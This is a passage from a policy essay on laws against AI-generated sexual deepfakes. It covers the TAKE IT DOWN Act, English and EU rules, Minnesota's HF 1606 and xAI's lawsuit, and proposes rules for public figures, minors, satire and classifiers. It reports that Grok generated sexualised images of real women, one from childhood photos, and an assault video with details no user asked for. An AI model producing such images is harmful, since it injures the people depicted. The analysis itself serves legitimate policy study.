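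The harm element gives satirists little protection, because a good caricature usually damages a reputation. The public-concern element matters more, but it is awkwardly worded, because it refers to "what is depicted". In the fifth test case, a realistic picture of two heads of government having sex, the alliance the maker wants to mock is clearly a matter of public concern, but the picture depicts only sex. A judge who read the Act literally would reach the same result as Judge Loucaides did with Mühl's painting. Minnesota's 2023 exemption is broader, because the fake only has to *relate* to a matter of public interest.

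The Act also leaves unclear whether it covers a fake nude with a large "AI-generated" label printed across it. If "as a whole" includes the label, a reasonable person can tell the picture from a real one, and there is no crime, even though the label makes little difference to the victim. If the label is ignored, the picture is still criminal.

The duty to remove images covers more than the crime does. Platforms that host users' posts had until 19 May 2026 to set up a complaints process. When a person sends valid notice that an intimate picture of them has appeared without their consent, the platform must remove it within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Since the May deadline, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has been able to enforce this duty, and it treats a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice.

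The removal duty does not repeat the criminal offense's elements on public concern and harm. It also protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, while a platform that wrongly leaves one up risks a penalty. Platforms therefore have a reason to remove pictures when in doubt. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The remark drew laughter, but a politician who files a notice against a realistic satirical nude has a good chance of having it removed, even if no prosecutor would charge the person who made it.

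### Britain, the European Union and Denmark

In England and Wales, creating an image can be a crime even if no one shares it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a purported intimate image of an adult without their consent, unless the maker reasonably believes the person consents. A second offence covers asking someone else to create one. The creation offence has been in force since February 2026. The image must appear to be a photograph or film, so the offence does not cover drawings. The definition of an intimate state is wider than the American one, since it includes exposed buttocks, and breasts or genitals covered only by underwear. It is less clear whether the definition covers someone in a bikini.

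The English offence has no exemption for satire or matters of public interest, only a defence of reasonable excuse, which the accused must prove. Whoever made the picture of the two leaders would have to persuade a court that mocking an alliance was a reasonable excuse for that picture.

A 2024 European Union directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making or altering images so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, if the maker then makes them public without consent and serious harm is likely. Member states have until June 2027 to write this into law. The directive expressly does not override freedom of expression or freedom of the arts, and it leaves each country to work out what that means. Given how much the German and Strasbourg judges disagreed in the Strauss and Mühl cases, the same picture could well be lawful in one member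 state and criminal in another.

In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both backed adding a ban on nudification systems to the EU's AI Act. The Parliament's version exempted systems whose developers had effective measures to stop users from making nudified images. This concession is important because a company could comply even if its precautions sometimes failed.

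Denmark took a different approach, through copyright law. A draft its government published in the summer of 2025 would let people object when someone publishes a realistic, digitally generated imitation of their appearance or voice without their consent. The draft covers more than sexual imagery and would apply, for example, to a fake of a minister giving a speech. Because it is so broad, it includes an exception for caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of those in power. The exception does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. Among the laws discussed here, only the Danish draft names satire, which is easier to do partly because its remedies are civil and do not include prison.

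### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Most of these laws apply only once someone shares or publishes a picture, so they do not address the harm of making it. In February 2026 three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they all knew and trusted had used ordinary photographs to make sexual fakes of more than 80 women, including them. One of the three, Molly Kelley, later said in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* that "the harm here is at creation".

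The legislature responded with House File 1606 (HF 1606). Lawmakers voted 197 to 1 in favour, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The governor signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

HF 1606 forbids anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture with it. A picture is nudified if the altered or generated version shows an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable individual did not show, and looks real enough that a reasonable viewer would believe the body part is that individual's own.

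The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's definitions for sexual assault, which list the genital area, groin, "inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". That list makes sense for unwanted touching but works much less well for pictures, because people's inner thighs are visible at any swimming pool.

HF 1606 has no consent element, so it covers a woman's request for a nude version of her own photograph. It applies whether or not the company knew about the picture or meant it to exist, and it has no exemption for matters of public interest. Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a user to nudify someone. Victims can also sue. The law's one exemption for toolmakers covers tools, such as Photoshop, where a human creator applies substantial "individualized technological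 or artistic skill and judgment".

| Law | What it forbids | Body parts or scenes | Must look real? | Does consent matter? | Room for satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 2016 | Sharing | Genitals, pubic area, anus, female nipple; sexual acts | Covers recordings only | Yes | Public-interest exemption |
| Minnesota, 2023 | Sharing a fake | Same, but any nipple | Yes | Yes | Public-interest exemption |
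| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime | Publishing online | Genitals, pubic area, anus, female nipple; sexual fluids or conduct | Yes, for forgeries | Yes | Public-concern element |
| England and Wales | Creating a fake, or requesting one | Also buttocks, and underwear | Must appear to be a photograph or film | Yes | Reasonable excuse |
| EU directive, 2024 | Making and then publishing | Sexually explicit activities | Must make the activity appear to have happened | Yes | General free-expression clause |
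| Danish draft, 2025 | Publishing an imitation | Any | Yes | Yes | Named exception |
| HF 1606 | Providing the tool | Also groin, inner thigh, buttocks, breast | Yes, for the body part | No | None beyond realism |

### X.AI v. Ellison

xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It did not defend nudification. Its own policy already forbids users to undress real people, and it accepted that Minnesota has a compelling interest in stopping such pictures. Its complaint was that HF 1606 catches much more, with no exception for pictures of political, artistic, journalistic or educational value, and that it punishes a company for its users' pictures however good the company's safeguards are. At the August hearing its lawyers asked for the definitions in the state's deepfake law and the federal Act, and for an exception for parody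 that would not depend on the picture looking unrealistic, as FOX 9 reported.

Its best examples were political. They were the Reflecting Pool picture (the third test case), in which Trump and members of his cabinet sit shirtless in the water, a picture of politicians in a boxing ring, and a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. If a man's chest is a "breast", and if viewers would believe the chest is his, a company that lets a user make the strongman picture faces the same maximum fine as one that lets a student digitally undress a classmate, because HF 1606 has no element that would separate the two.

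xAI's preferred fix would not have worked perfectly, though. The state's deepfake law, whose definitions it wanted to borrow, counts male nipples too. The strongman would be safe under that law only because of its public-interest exemption. Under the federal list he would never have been in danger.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied on 14 August in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It mainly argued that HF 1606 regulates what a tool can do, not the content of speech. It compared nudification software to lock picks and to devices for breaking the copy protection on films, which a federal court has treated as conduct. If the state's argument is right, the law faces only intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show a substantial interest and must not burden much more speech than it needs to.

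The lock-pick comparison works well for an app that only undresses people, but badly for Grok, which also makes coloring pages and advertisements. A lock pick is the same object whichever door it opens, whereas whether Grok has broken HF 1606 depends entirely on the picture it produces. Someone has to look at that picture to see whether it shows a realistic breast. The state answers that looking at speech does not always make a rule content-based, and that HF 1606 treats politicians and pop stars alike. A court could accept that. But a rule that a judge can apply only by examining the picture seems to me closer to *Casillas*, where the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny, than to a ban on lock picks.

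On satire, the state made three arguments that sit badly together.

The state first told the court that xAI was wrong about the pictures of politicians in the pool and the boxing ring, without explaining why. The reason could be that a man's chest is not a "breast", or that the pictures are too obviously fake. The state did suggest that the federal court ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what "intimate part" covers. Elsewhere it accepted that HF 1606 covers a picture of a fully clothed person redrawn in a Speedo, because that person, unlike a competitive swimmer, had not chosen to appear that way. That reading would make most bikini edits on X unlawful in Minnesota, which is surely what the legislature wanted. It would also outlaw a realistic picture of a governor in a Speedo, made to mock a disastrous beach holiday.

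It then argued that people could still make the strongman satire by other means, such as Photoshop, where the result would be easier to recognise as fake. This is an odd alternative to offer satirists, because many Photoshopped images fool people, and in practice it allows the picture only to those with the money or skill to make it by hand.

Finally, the state argued that the law "fully exempts parody and satire" because the realism clause excludes anything that a reasonable person would not believe. If that were so, the strongman's maker would not need to use Photoshop to comply with the law. The state relied on *Falwell* and a later libel case, which protect parody that nobody could take as stating facts. But satire can also use a realistic picture to make its point, as the *South Park* film does.

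The clause is also narrower than the state's description of it. The test in HF 1606 is whether a viewer would believe that the *body part* belongs to the person, not whether the viewer would believe the scene. Viewers wouldn't believe that the president held a cabinet meeting on a gold inflatable chair in a public pool, but they might well accept the chest as his, or as close enough. A generator that puts a plausible body in an absurd scene could therefore break the law even if the picture deceives nobody about anything that matters. The federal Act avoids this problem because its test applies to the picture as a whole.

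The state could also point to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Christopher Kohls had posted an AI video in which Kamala Harris appeared to say things she never said, and had labelled it "PARODY". The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed that Kohls lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, because the law covers only videos realistic enough to be believed. The ruling suggests that a clear label can take a picture outside a realism clause. But a label can be lost when a video is shared. Elon Musk shared the same video without mentioning that it was a parody or AI-made, and a state legislator then passed on Musk's version.

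The state's best point was that xAI gave no count of the lawful pictures HF 1606 would block, though it told the court that it had suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made more than 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material. A company that challenges a whole law before anyone has enforced it must show that a substantial share of the law's applications are unconstitutional. The Grok data fit the state's view, since few of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures. Realistic, unclothed political satire must be a small fraction of what HF 1606 stops. That may be enough for the state to win, but the law would still block that satire.

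The state also argued that xAI could not speak for its users, because xAI itself forbids the same pictures the law does. This is partly right, since xAI's policy and HF 1606 both forbid fake nudes. But a picture that shows an inner thigh or a man's bare chest is often neither nude nor sexual, and on such pictures the company and its users want the same thing.

The US Justice Department joined the dispute over Minnesota's nudify ban on 18 August. It argued that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether to block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

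### What the judges decided

No judge has yet published an opinion on whether HF 1606 is constitutional. xAI asked for an emergency order on 29 July. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) refused it two days later, because the company's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law suggested that the harm was not immediate. On 4 September the same judge, Donovan Frank, also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. He again stressed the delay, found no irreparable harm, and wrote that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. AI Challenge Watch's case-tracking page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification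 app law over xAI objection*.

xAI appealed the same day. Frank refused to suspend the law in the meantime, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported on 9 September. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit did suspend it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was a single sentence with no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays from CBS. Appeals judges normally consider who is likely to win before they grant such an order, so it is probably a good sign for xAI. But nobody outside the court knows whether the judges were worried about the missing satire exception, the body parts, the strict liability or something else.

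The appeal was still under review on 4 November, when Kosseff wrote that it may settle what a company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable for its users' pictures. A ruling on that question could decide the case without addressing satire.

Before HF 1606 was suspended, xAI responded to it by switching off nudification for users in Minnesota, and reported that it was moderating over 10% more of their image-editing requests, according to Ticong (2026) in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. The figure doesn't separate abuse that xAI had been missing from legitimate requests, such as swimwear advertisements or images of shirtless senators. The additional requests presumably included both, but xAI has an interest in describing them as legitimate.

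### The missing element

Unlike most of the other laws, HF 1606 has no consent element, state-of-mind element or exception for matters of public interest. Of these, only the public-interest exception protects satire directly.

A consent element would protect the shop that sells bikinis and the woman who edits her own selfie, so a policy should have one, but it would not help satirists, who do not get consent. A state-of-mind element protects companies and indirectly helps satirists. Without one, a company that faces $500,000 for each mistake, whatever precautions it took, will set its classifier's cut-off very low and accept many wrongful blocks. But even if HF 1606 had a state-of-mind element, a company that knowingly allowed the realistic strongman image would still break the law.

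The effect of leaving out a public-interest exception depends on which body parts the law lists. With the short federal list, a rule without the exception would still allow the Reflecting Pool picture and other pictures of shirtless politicians. The only satire it would forbid is realistic satire that involves nudity or sex. With the long Minnesota list, the same rule would also cover pictures of politicians in swimming trunks. HF 1606 combined the longest list with the smallest exception, which is mostly why xAI found sympathetic examples so easily.

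I think shortening the list would be a mistake for an image generator. A company that copied the federal list into its policy would permit the politician in a bikini, along with most of the sexualized images Grok made of ordinary women on X. The long list is right for private people, who have done nothing that a bikini edit could comment on. It needs an exception for public figures, and somebody then has to judge when a picture of a half-dressed politician relates to something the politician has done.

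## Deciding who is shown: public figures, private people and children

An exception for public figures needs a definition of who counts as one. Age has to be settled first, because if the person shown is a child, it doesn't matter whether they are a public figure.

### Children and people who may be children

The company should refuse any request for a sexual or undressed picture of someone who is a child or looks like one, whatever reason the user gives. A president's teenage son and a 16-year-old film star need the same protection as a child who isn't famous. This restricts satire very little, since satirists can mock a president's family without such pictures of the children.

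The rule on children should apply if a person's real age, their age in the uploaded photograph or their apparent age in the generated picture is under 18, since all three can differ. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator, sued xAI in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked. Neither her present age nor her public following excuses a sexual picture of her as a child.

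Many of these cases have happened in schools. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites press reports of boys who made fake nudes of classmates from prom photographs and showed them on the school bus. It also reports that the US clearing house for child abuse material had received more than 440,000 reports of AI-made images by June 2025. If the classmate in the sixth test case is under 18, no further questions are needed, even if the whole class took the picture as a joke.

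The age of the person in a picture is often unknown, and neither people nor software can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by sight. British shops that sell alcohol ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are over 18. An image generator can use a similar margin and refuse to undress anyone who looks younger than their mid-twenties, unless it has better evidence of their age than the user's word. A published date of birth is enough for a minister, so satirists can still depict politicians who look young. The rule mainly restricts young adults who want to edit their own pictures, and the company could let them prove their age.

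The rule should cover nudity and sexual content but not other jokes about age. In 2018, protesters in London flew a balloon of Donald Trump as a baby in a nappy. A classifier that flags every bare-chested infant would block a drawing of that balloon.

### How courts decide who is public

To decide whether an adult is a public figure, American courts start from *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a libel case. Elmer Gertz was a lawyer for the family of a young man whom a Chicago policeman had murdered. A magazine falsely called Gertz a Leninist and a "Communist-fronter", and portrayed him as an architect of the policeman's prosecution. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether Gertz must prove actual malice, as a public figure would.

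The justices gave two reasons for making public figures prove more than private people. Public figures can usually reach an audience to correct a falsehood. More importantly, they have chosen a role that invites scrutiny, as anyone who runs for office does.

On that basis the Court described two kinds of public figure. Someone with "pervasive fame or notoriety" is a public figure for all purposes. Much more often, a person enters a particular controversy and becomes a public figure only on the issues involved. The Court found that Gertz was neither. He had written books and served on housing committees for the mayor, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. In the policeman's case he had only represented his client, and he never discussed it with the press.

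The limited-purpose category is useful for an image policy because it makes what a person must tolerate depend on the topic. A doctor who campaigns against vaccines has to put up with caricatures about vaccines, but her marriage stays private. Judges struggle to apply the category, however, and McKechnie (2014) cites a federal appeals court that compared defining a public figure to nailing a jellyfish to the wall. Moderators have far less time than judges to decide.

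The European Court of Human Rights has moved away from fixed categories. German courts had treated Princess Caroline of Monaco as a public figure "par excellence", who had to tolerate photographs of her daily life. In 2004 the European judges found that this category did not protect her private life well enough, as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Balancing Privacy and Public Interest on the Slopes of St. Moritz* explains. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights set out what national courts should weigh instead:

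- what the photograph or article adds to a debate of general interest;
- how well known the person is, and whether the subject is their public role or their private life;
- how the person has behaved towards the press, although past cooperation does not strip them of all protection;
- the content and form of the publication, and how far it spread;
- how the photographer got the picture, whether the person consented, and how serious the intrusion was.

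The 2012 case concerned a photograph of Caroline and her husband on a skiing holiday. German judges had allowed its publication because the accompanying article discussed the illness of her father, the reigning prince. The couple objected that editors could add a few sentences to any holiday picture to manufacture a public interest. They lost, but their objection applies even more to image generators, where a user can attach a political sentence to any request. The last two criteria partly address this problem, because a thin connection to public affairs may be enough to justify a photograph of two clothed people on holiday but would do much less to justify a fake nude.

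### Spouses, viral strangers and councillors

Marriage to a politician does not make someone a public figure. *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976) arose from the divorce of a tyre heir and his wife. *Time* magazine argued that the wife was a public figure because a Florida court had called the divorce a "cause celebre". The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, even though she had held press conferences during the case, because not every controversy that interests the public is a public controversy. In Caroline's case, the couple said that the public had never heard of her husband until photographers began to pursue him after the wedding. The European judges noted that they had not regarded even a president's rumoured marital troubles as a matter of general interest.

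A spouse who gives campaign speeches or runs a government programme becomes a public figure in relation to that work. A prime minister's husband who does neither is a private person, and his wife's office does not justify generating a picture of him in his underwear.

A private person who goes viral is harder to classify, because *Gertz* supports either answer. The Court wrote that truly involuntary public figures must be "exceedingly rare", but also that a person may be "drawn into" a controversy. A woman whose outburst on a plane reaches 50 million viewers seems to have been drawn in, but neither of the Court's reasons applies to her, since she did not seek attention and has no press office. A policy should treat her as private. Users could still joke about her, because a caricature of her shouting at the cabin crew is not an intimate image and needs no exception.

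A town councillor chooses public office, and American courts have applied the public-official rule to officials as junior as a deputy sheriff. The councillor in the Elvas cartoons was therefore a public figure in her work for the town. But she was probably little known outside it, and she could not reach an audience as a minister can. The European criteria suit her case better than a yes-or-no category, because they let a judge give her less protection than a private person and more than a prime minister.

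### Whether public status extends to the body

Many people would protect a senator and a student equally against sexual pictures. They argue that public life lowers a person's protection against criticism but not against sexual depiction. The argument holds only if the reasons given in *Gertz* for the lower protection do not extend to sexual pictures, and if satirists can manage without such pictures.

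The reasons *Gertz* gave for protecting public figures less mostly do not cover sexual images of them. A candidate accepts questions about honesty and competence. The Court extended the public's interest to "anything which might touch on an official's fitness for office", which could include a minister's affair with a lobbyist. But a generated nude contains no information about anyone's fitness for office, because the body is invented. A public figure's ability to answer back is not much use either. An MP can publish receipts to rebut a false story about expenses, but she has nothing to rebut in a picture that everybody knows is fake, and a public complaint may bring it more viewers. *Falwell* is a difficulty for this view, since it denied a public figure damages for an invented sexual story, although that story was in words.

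A case about Muhammad Ali seems to support this. In February 1978 the magazine *Playgirl* printed a drawing of a nude black man seated in the corner of a boxing ring. Its lawyers argued that an athlete who had so stridently sought publicity could not claim privacy. In *Ali v. Playgirl, Inc.* (1978), Judge Gagliardi of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected that defence and ordered a preliminary halt to further distribution. The picture was a drawing, so the order did not depend on anyone mistaking it for a photograph.

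The judge's grounds were commercial, however. New York law forbade using a person's picture for trade without written consent, and Ali also had a right to the market value of his likeness. The nudity mattered mainly because it might damage a "marketable reputation", and a clothed portrait on a cereal box would have raised much the same claim. The judge also found the picture not newsworthy, partly because it was fictional and fell somewhere between art and cartoon. A great deal of satire would fail by that reasoning too. Later courts have been more careful. In a case about drawings of the Three Stooges, the California Supreme Court held that the right of publicity is "not a right of censorship", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and used Andy Warhol's portraits as an example of protected comment on celebrity. *Ali* therefore shows that people do not lose control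 over their image by becoming famous, but it is weak authority for a special rule about sex.

The claim that satirists can do without the naked body is the weakest part of the argument, because some satire, such as the story of the naked emperor, depends on nudity. Obscene prints of Marie Antoinette, which circulated widely before and during the French Revolution, were political. They also show what is wrong with much of the genre, because they attacked the queen's supposed sexual appetites when the king held the power.

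The history of satire is a reason not to ban all naked depictions of politicians. It is a weaker guide to realistic sexual pictures, which older satirists could not make. When the subject is a public figure, a policy should therefore consider what the picture shows, how real it looks and what it comments on. When the subject is a private person, the policy should prohibit any sexual or undressed picture made without consent, even a drawing.

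### Whom people target

People who make sexual fakes of politicians mostly choose women. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies online harms, searched eleven deepfake sites and found 35,239 mentions of 26 members of Congress. Its report, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, found that nearly one in six women in Congress was affected, compared with one in 386 men. After the group told the members, the sites removed all or almost all of the pictures of many of them. The group noted that women without the resources of a member of Congress were unlikely to get the same result.

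In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched 160 sites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. The names of about one in 14 women and one in 500 men appeared, and women who were ministers or party leaders were more exposed than their junior colleagues. In a follow-up, *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found that 46 women and four men among the 720 members of the European Parliament were "depicted in or associated with" such material.

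"Associated with" covers several kinds of findings. For 22 members, the researchers found a page that set the politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification app. For others, they found only old search results whose content was gone. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women in the Parliament. That is probably an undercount, since a search by name on known sites misses private chats and unlabelled pictures. But anyone who quotes the larger figure of one in six should say that most of the cases it counts are not pictures.

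Shultz and colleagues cite research by the German organisation HateAid, which found that 22% of women politicians who had suffered digital violence had considered leaving politics. The survey covers more than deepfakes. Still, courts ask public figures to tolerate more than private people so that public debate stays open, and pictures that drive women out of politics undermine that purpose.

### An MP sues

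Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, condemned Grok's undressing of women on 6 January 2026. About five days later, users began asking Grok for similar pictures of her. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), one video that Grok made from a television interview shows a group of men assaulting her, and her filing says it includes details no user requested. In June she sued xAI for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law.

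The company, now called SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. It says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), it argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the rest as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. This applies libel's believability test to privacy, where it fits badly, because the right to control the use of one's image that the judges described in *Von Hannover (No. 2)* does not depend on whether anyone is fooled. The company can reply that lack of realism helped the artists in the Mühl case.

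Asato also wants an order for "effective and permanent technical measures". Claims Journal describes these as measures against manipulated images of her, and JURIST as measures against any generated image of her. The broader version would also block satire, such as a Grok image of Asato, an elected politician, asleep on the benches of the House of Commons. An order limited to sexual and undressed images would give her most of the protection and still allow such satire. Under either version, the company would have to recognise her every time.

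### How a system can tell who is shown

The simplest method is to check the request for names, which needs no record of anyone's face. But many people share a name. When Shultz tested the search method with 100 invented names, seven matched real adult performers. Many requests contain no name, particularly requests to edit a photograph. The picture's text may also omit the name. *Playgirl* captioned its drawing "Mystery Man", and the judge recognised Ali from his features, the boxing ring and a verse that called him "the Greatest".

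A model that looks at the picture can use the same clues, but it works best for people whose photographs are widely published. If a company allows more for people the model recognizes as public figures, a private woman mistaken for an actress loses her protection. If the company refuses only when the model recognizes the person, anyone it doesn't recognize is left unprotected.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED tried problematic prompts on several of Grok's rivals in June 2026. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Gemini refused one and produced an image of a celebrity in a giant's hand for another. Results with celebrities reveal little about how well a system protects private people. Musk has said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans". To apply that rule, a system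 has to determine that a face doesn't belong to any real person, which is much harder than recognizing a celebrity.

Better recognition would also create a privacy risk, because a model that could name a town councillor from a photograph could probably name a stranger on a bus.

Face matching compares an uploaded photograph with a stored set of faces, and it makes more errors as the set grows. Suppose a company stores 10,000 faces and its software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. About 1% of uploads that show none of those 10,000 people would still produce a match. The company would also hold biometric data, which European data protection law tightly restricts, and a leak would expose the faces of people who had asked for protection. A one-to-one check is easier to justify. A user who wants to edit her own selfie takes a live photograph, the software compares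 the two, and the company deletes both. This check does not help a shop that has hired a model, because the shop needs the model's own permission.

An opt-out list blocks pictures of people who sign up, as Asato's order would do for one person. This leaves the work to victims, who often learn about a picture only after it has spread. Shultz and colleagues make the same criticism of takedown laws. Politicians would also sign up to escape ridicule, so an opt-out list should cover only intimate images. A consent list allows intimate images only of people who have agreed to them. This is the better design for private people, although the company must check that each consent is genuine and let people withdraw it.

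None of these methods can establish that a person is private, because there is no record of private people to check. A company should therefore treat anyone whose face it does not recognise as private. This will usually be correct, since few of the images in the Grok sample showed public figures. Mistaking a public figure for a private person also does less harm than the reverse. Someone may be unable to get a nude cartoon of an obscure official, but a student whose classmates receive a fake nude may live with it for years. This default also spares the company from identifying most people, since it only has to know that a woman in an uploaded photograph is real to refuse to undress her.

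This default hinders local satirists, because their targets are the public figures that software is least likely to recognize. A company can reduce the problem by letting a user name the official and the office, and having a reviewer check the claim against the town's website. During the review, the user can still generate an image of the mayor as a donkey in a suit, since that is not an intimate image of anyone.

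## Deciding what is shown and whether a viewer would believe it

After establishing who is in a picture, a reviewer has to describe what the picture shows of that person. "Nude" and "sexual" are too blunt for this, because most of the pictures Grok made of women on X were not nudes, and a lot of nudity in political satire is not sexual. A scale of five steps separates the cases better:

- *Ordinary bare skin.* The person shows no more than people normally show in that setting, like a man's chest at a swimming pool.
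- *Imposed revealing clothing.* The user has put the person in underwear, swimwear, a see-through dress or a fetish costume that they were not wearing in the original photograph, or would not wear in the scene.
- *Non-sexual nudity.* The person is naked, but nothing in the pose or setting is sexual.
- *Sexualised pose.* The posture, camera angle or expression presents the person as sexually available, whatever they are wearing.
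- *Sexual act.*

A picture belongs on the highest step that any part of it reaches. The order is only a rough guide to harm, because the lower steps mostly measure visible skin and the upper ones measure sexual meaning. For example, a cartoon of a naked prime minister ranks above a realistic picture of a town councillor in lingerie, even though the picture of the councillor is more harmful.

| Test case | Step | Where the difficulty lies |
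|---|---|---|
| The naked emperor | Non-sexual nudity | The story makes him naked, but the drawing shows only a belly |
| The *South Park* video | Non-sexual nudity | It shows realistic genitals, which are the joke |
| The Reflecting Pool picture | Ordinary bare skin for the men | The woman wears a bikini, and she may not be a real person |
| The politician in a bikini | Imposed revealing clothing | Her clothes would be normal on a beach |
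| The two leaders | Sexual act | None at this stage |
| The classmate | Non-sexual nudity, if the student is just standing there | It shares a step with the emperor |

The last row shows why the scale can't be the whole rule. The pose in the classmate's picture is correctly labeled "non-sexual," but that label doesn't reflect why someone made the picture. The student's age or private status already decides that case, since every step above ordinary bare skin on the scale requires a private adult's consent.

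Sexualised poses can also be hard to judge, because satirists like to use real photographs of politicians eating ice cream or bending down to pick up papers. A reviewer can check whether the user changed the pose or only reused an awkward one from an existing photograph. In their study of Grok, Fontana and colleagues found that users had changed the pose or viewing angle in 20.2% of the confirmed cases of non-consensual intimate imagery.

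### Why revealing clothing is the hardest step

Most of the requests also fall at the revealing clothing step. Fontana and colleagues collected their conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, more than a month after X's ban on revealing clothing. Users asked for clothing that revealed more in 60.4% of the 1,526 confirmed cases, for a sexualised outfit in 54.1%, and for the removal of clothes or more nudity in 42.2%, with many conversations falling into several of these categories. Only 5.2% involved a request for swimwear. X may have become better at stopping bikinis, or users may have wanted other things, but a rule against swimwear alone would have missed nearly all of these pictures.

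The same garment means different things in different places, so longer lists of garments don't solve the problem. A wrestler's singlet is tighter than most underwear but ordinary at a match. A bikini is unremarkable on a beach but humiliating at a press conference. The meaning of some clothing, such as the hijab, also depends on who normally wears it.

It is better to ask what the user changed. A reviewer, or a model with access to the uploaded photograph, can compare it with the finished picture and check whether the person has lost clothing and whether the new scene explains the change. If a user moves a minister from parliament to a swimming pool, swimwear is to be expected. If she is still standing at the lectern and only her clothes have changed, the purpose of the edit was to change them. The comparison has to start from the first photograph. Three-quarters of the conversations that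 Fontana and colleagues confirmed combined two or more kinds of change, and they warn that small edits can look innocuous in isolation.

Comparison doesn't settle cases where the costume is the joke. The researchers' examples of a "specific costume swap" include a request to put Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume with thigh-high boots. Their data counts this as intimate imagery, which is correct under a definition based on clothing. But people have long mocked powerful men by dressing them up, and many viewers would see a caricature. A blanket exemption for funny costumes would be worse, since it would cover most of the bunny suits that users put on women. The lingerie on the sow in the Elvas cartoons raised the same difficulty.

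A policy can reduce the problem by setting different rules for drawn and realistic images of public figures. It can allow a drawing of Trump in the bunny suit, and one of a female president in the same suit. It should allow a realistic version only if the scene explains the clothing or the image makes a recognisable point about the politician's conduct. This is stricter than the federal list of body parts and looser than Minnesota's HF 1606.

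### What classifiers get wrong

People disagree about these steps even when they have agreed on instructions. Three of the Fontana researchers separately judged the same 200 conversations, deciding whether the user had asked for intimate imagery and whether Grok had complied. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.725 for the request and 0.736 for compliance. That is substantial, but a five-step scale would probably produce more disagreement than these yes-or-no questions. Some of their disputes were about missing evidence, such as whether the picture showed a real person. Others were about whether the picture was intimate at all, or whether an edit had made it more so.

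Their model, Qwen3.5, raised many false alarms but seemed to miss very few cases, finding over 98% of those the annotators recognised in the sample of 200.

The 98% probably overstates how much of the abuse the model found. The model had flagged half of the conversations in the sample, but in the full data it left about 47,000 of 50,041 unflagged. A rate of 98% in this sample means that it missed about one case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If it missed cases at the same rate in the other unflagged conversations, it missed about 470 in total and found only three-quarters of the abuse. This estimate rests on about one case, so the true number could be much lower or higher. Fontana and colleagues think that missed cases are probably limited. A company that wants to know how much its classifier misses should have people check several thousand of the pictures it lets through.

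Classifiers also make different errors for men and women. In 2023 the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested image classifiers from large technology companies for the Guardian, and found that they rated pictures of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable pictures of men. Mauro also photographed himself bare-chested and then wearing a bra, and Microsoft's tool rated the picture with the bra as far more suggestive. Since the bra covered more of him, the tool had apparently learned to associate the garment with sexual pictures.

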